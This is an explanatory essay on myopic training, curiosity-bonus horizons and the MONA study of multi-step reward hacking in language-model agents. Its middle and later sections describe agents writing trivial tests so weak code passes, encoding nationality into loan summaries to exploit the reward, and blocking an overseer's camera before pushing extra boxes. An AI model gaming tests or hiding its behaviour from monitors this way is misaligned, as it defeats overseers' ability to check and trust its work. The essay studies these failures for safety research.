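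The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues against myopic training, partly because it need not produce myopic thinking. The ideal feedback on an action would already reflect all its long-run consequences, so an agent that wants good feedback must predict them. This argument doesn't apply directly to random network distillation, whose bonus depends only on how unfamiliar the current screen is. But the agent still needs long-range predictions for the task, and γ_I doesn't prevent it from making them.

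Ngo also objects that myopic training makes the supervisor's job much harder. If an agent sends an email, the supervisor can ordinarily wait for the reply before assigning a reward, but under myopic training must judge the email at once. This objection is much weaker when only curiosity is myopic, because the system computes the curiosity bonus automatically and the task reward can still arrive late. Exploration suffers instead, as in the examples of the unsaved keys and the unbuilt telescope.

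His third objection is that it is hard to tamper with a reward by accident, so designers should worry about the intention to tamper, which myopic training may not prevent. But an agent can inflate a curiosity bonus by accident, for example by stepping back and forth between two rooms to see unpredictable screens, and a short horizon doesn't stop this.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *MONA*, agrees with Ngo that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but defends it on other grounds. He argues that small mistakes in a long-run reward can cause catastrophic plans to be rewarded, while small mistakes in a person's approval of single actions rarely do, because the person would disapprove of the steps. *MONA* relies on this by combining short-sighted training with an overseer's far-sighted judgement. A short curiosity horizon provides only the short-sighted training. It limits how much reward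 a mistaken bonus can add, but a novelty bonus still rewards a dangerous discovery as readily as a harmless one.

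## What do experiments on language models add?

Several recent methods train language models with curiosity bonuses, but none of those described below discounts the bonus more heavily than the task reward. The closest controlled test, MONA, shortens the horizon of every reward. It shows that a short enough horizon can remove the incentive to prepare for a later payoff, but only if no long-horizon reward remains.

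### Tokens, replies and turns

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Designers can define a step as one token, one reply, or one turn of a longer task in which the model acts and then reads the result. The same γ gives a very different horizon in each case. The table assumes that the agent writes 500 tokens per turn.

| One step is | γ | Effective horizon in tokens | Effective horizon in turns | Weight on a reward ten turns ahead |
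|---|---|---|---|---|
| a token | 0.99 | 100 | 0.2 | almost 0 |
| a token | 0.999 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.007 |
| a turn | 0.9 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.35 |
| a turn | 0.99 | 50,000 | 100 | 0.90 |

To get the horizon in the last row while counting in tokens, a designer would need a γ of about 0.99998.

Designers commonly set γ to 1 within a reply. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a lower value keeps the return finite when a task never ends, but every reply ends. To reduce noise in long replies, some training programs still use a γ slightly below 1 when they calculate advantages, but they leave the final reward undiscounted.

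Discounting by token also favours short replies, because the reward for a correct answer arrives at the end. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer is worth 0.37 at the first token if the reply is 1,000 tokens long, and 0.05 if it is 3,000. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this effect to get shorter correct answers.

Even with a γ of 1, training does not reward the model for what happens after the episode ends. If training scores each reply separately, it ignores later replies, as if γ were 0 from one reply to the next. How far-sighted the training is therefore depends on where the episode ends as well as on the discount factor.

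### Curiosity about whole replies

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count how often a model had produced similar reasoning. This worked badly, because their method put most replies into the same few categories. They turned to the model's own surprise at what it had written:

curiosity bonus = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply and p is the probability the model gave to each token it chose. The bonus is large for replies to which the model gave a low probability. Dai and colleagues cap it at a third of the size of the task reward, so an unusual wrong answer can't score better than a correct one.

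In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote eight replies to each maths problem. The training algorithm compared the replies' total rewards and gave every token in a reply the same advantage. The curiosity bonus and the task reward therefore had the same horizon, which was the whole reply. Adding the bonus and reducing it during training raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. When the bonus was kept at full strength, the average stayed at 48.2.

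Dai and colleagues' other bonus applies to single tokens. They train several value heads on different samples of the data, and a token's bonus is the amount by which the heads disagree after it. With 16 heads, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6. The system adds this bonus to the token's advantage after summing the task part, so earlier tokens get no credit for it. In this respect the bonus works much like one with γ_I = 0, although they don't present it as a choice of horizon.

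Even so, this bonus can reward uncertainty about distant events. Each value head predicts the reward for the finished reply, so the heads' predictions may differ when it is unclear whether an argument will work out thousands of tokens later. The agent gets the bonus for that uncertainty immediately, and lowering γ_I would not change this.

Other methods also work with whole replies. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) presents IMAGINE, first called i-MENTOR, which adapts random network distillation to complete reasoning sequences. It adds the bonus only after calculating the advantage from the task reward and, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), only for incorrect answers. *Count Counts* (2025) uses approximate counts from a network trained to estimate how often the model has visited a state. The survey leaves open whether prediction errors and approximate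 counts capture meaningful novelty in reasoning.

### Curiosity over many turns

Longer tasks are closer to the Atari setting, because the agent can move around and see new things. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on household tasks described in text and on a simulated shopping site. The agents often got stuck, for example by repeating an impossible action until they ran out of turns. Penalizing any turn whose observation had already appeared in the episode raised success rates above those of recent methods and reduced repeated and invalid actions.

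The penalty and the task reward share one discount factor, but the sign of the bonus matters, as it did in Breakout. An agent that is only penalized for repeated observations loses no future bonuses when it shuts down, and may even avoid some penalties. This form of curiosity therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown, whatever the horizon. It can still give the agent a reason to get a tool, if the tool would show it something new when it would otherwise see the same things again.

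Language models may also need curiosity bonuses less than Atari agents do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that search for documents to answer questions. In one version, the agent received an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. Training on the task reward alone expanded the agent's abilities more. One likely reason is that the untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem. The comparison is weak because a hardware problem stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps.

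The nearest thing to separate discount factors is in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which concerns a penalty for repetitive text rather than a curiosity bonus. The researchers changed PPO so that each kind of reward has its own discount factor:

advantage = Σ (γ_1^k · r_1,k + γ_2^k · r_2,k + …) − value estimate

Here r_1,k is the first kind of reward k tokens ahead, and so on. A low discount factor worked best for the repetition penalty, because it applied the penalty to the tokens that caused the repetition. A high one worked best for correctness. When the researchers lowered the discount factor for correctness, the model started quickly abandoning any approach that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. As with random network distillation, the researchers used different discount factors to improve performance rather than safety.

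### What MONA tested

*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests whether a short horizon prevents multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The hack is multi-step if no single step would be enough. A plan to build a telescope for later discoveries has the same structure, because the early steps lead to reward only through the later ones.

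A MONA agent maximises the reward for the current step plus an overseer's approval of that step. Nothing later counts, so γ is 0 between steps. The overseer must base the approval on how useful the action is expected to be, without seeing how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in three environments.

In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a small programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward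 but did better on those tests. Both models were rewarded by the same rules at each step, but only ordinary training also used the reward for the code to reinforce the choice of tests.

In the second environment, the model reviews loan applications. It first writes a summary of each application that leaves out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model beat this limit by making its summaries more positive or negative depending on nationality. When the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications, its score fell sharply. The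 model trained with MONA scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

The third environment is a 4-by-4 grid with a hole and two boxes. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, at which point a camera sees the box and ends the episode. But the agent can first block the camera with a box, then push both boxes into the hole for twice the reward. This is the clearest case of preparation, since blocking the camera earns nothing by itself.

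Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid. The longer the horizon was, the more often the agent blocked the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the hack appeared only at longer horizons. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. So the method can remove the hack after the agent has learned it, as well as keep the agent from discovering it.

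### The cost, and what later work found

MONA agents earn less measured reward almost by definition. In the loan environment, the lost reward was exactly the part that came from using nationality. A more serious drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose reward hacks developers could still detect and fix.

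The approval in the grid came from a perfect calculation of each move's usefulness. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval from simple models that learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to the hack. The table compares the best of these runs with the original results.

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
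|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is not good evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it. The result also comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath notes that longer training could bring back either the intended behavior or the hack.

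A short horizon also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming environment, for example, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar problem in chat models, which the researchers trained first on single replies and then on whole conversations. In both cases, the reward model's score kept rising, while results on a separate benchmark improved at first and then got worse. Some of the same tricks appeared in both, including ones that raise the score within a single reply and so work at any horizon, such as putting several questions into one reply.

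### What carries over to curiosity

MONA shortens the horizon of all reward, while random network distillation shortens only the horizon of the bonus. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state, while MONA limits that incentive to the immediate state and rewards. In their theorem, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect a reward that counts by changing that thing, and under MONA later rewards don't count.

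Setting γ_I to 0 would remove only the incentives that work through later curiosity bonuses. In the programming environment, it would not change the incentive to write trivial tests, because that incentive comes from the reward for the code.

A horizon of one step is also much stricter than a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the agent in the grid can push a box into the hole at step 10, or block the camera first and push boxes in at steps 20 and 30. Leaving out the small penalty for each step, the hack is worth more if

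γ^20 + γ^30 > γ^10

This holds for any γ above about 0.953, a horizon of 21 steps. If the rewards were curiosity bonuses of equal size, an agent with γ_I = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, would still block the camera. MONA's success with a one-step horizon is therefore little evidence that a 100-step curiosity horizon would prevent short preparations like this one.

Shortening the horizon, even to one step, changes only what training rewards, and a language model already has habits before this training starts. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality when they meant to penalise this. With ordinary training, the model still left nationality out of its summaries, probably because it already tended not to mention it. Similarly, a model that has learned from human text to investigate and plan ahead might keep doing so whatever the value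 of γ_I.

The overseer's approval might be the more useful part of MONA for curiosity. A designer could keep the curiosity horizon short and have an overseer choose which preparations to reward, such as building a microscope or saving two keys for the last room. This could restore some of the exploration that a short horizon prevents. But the overseer would have to approve them before anyone knew what the agent had discovered. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval in the loan environment on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the agent again learned to smuggle nationality into its summaries.
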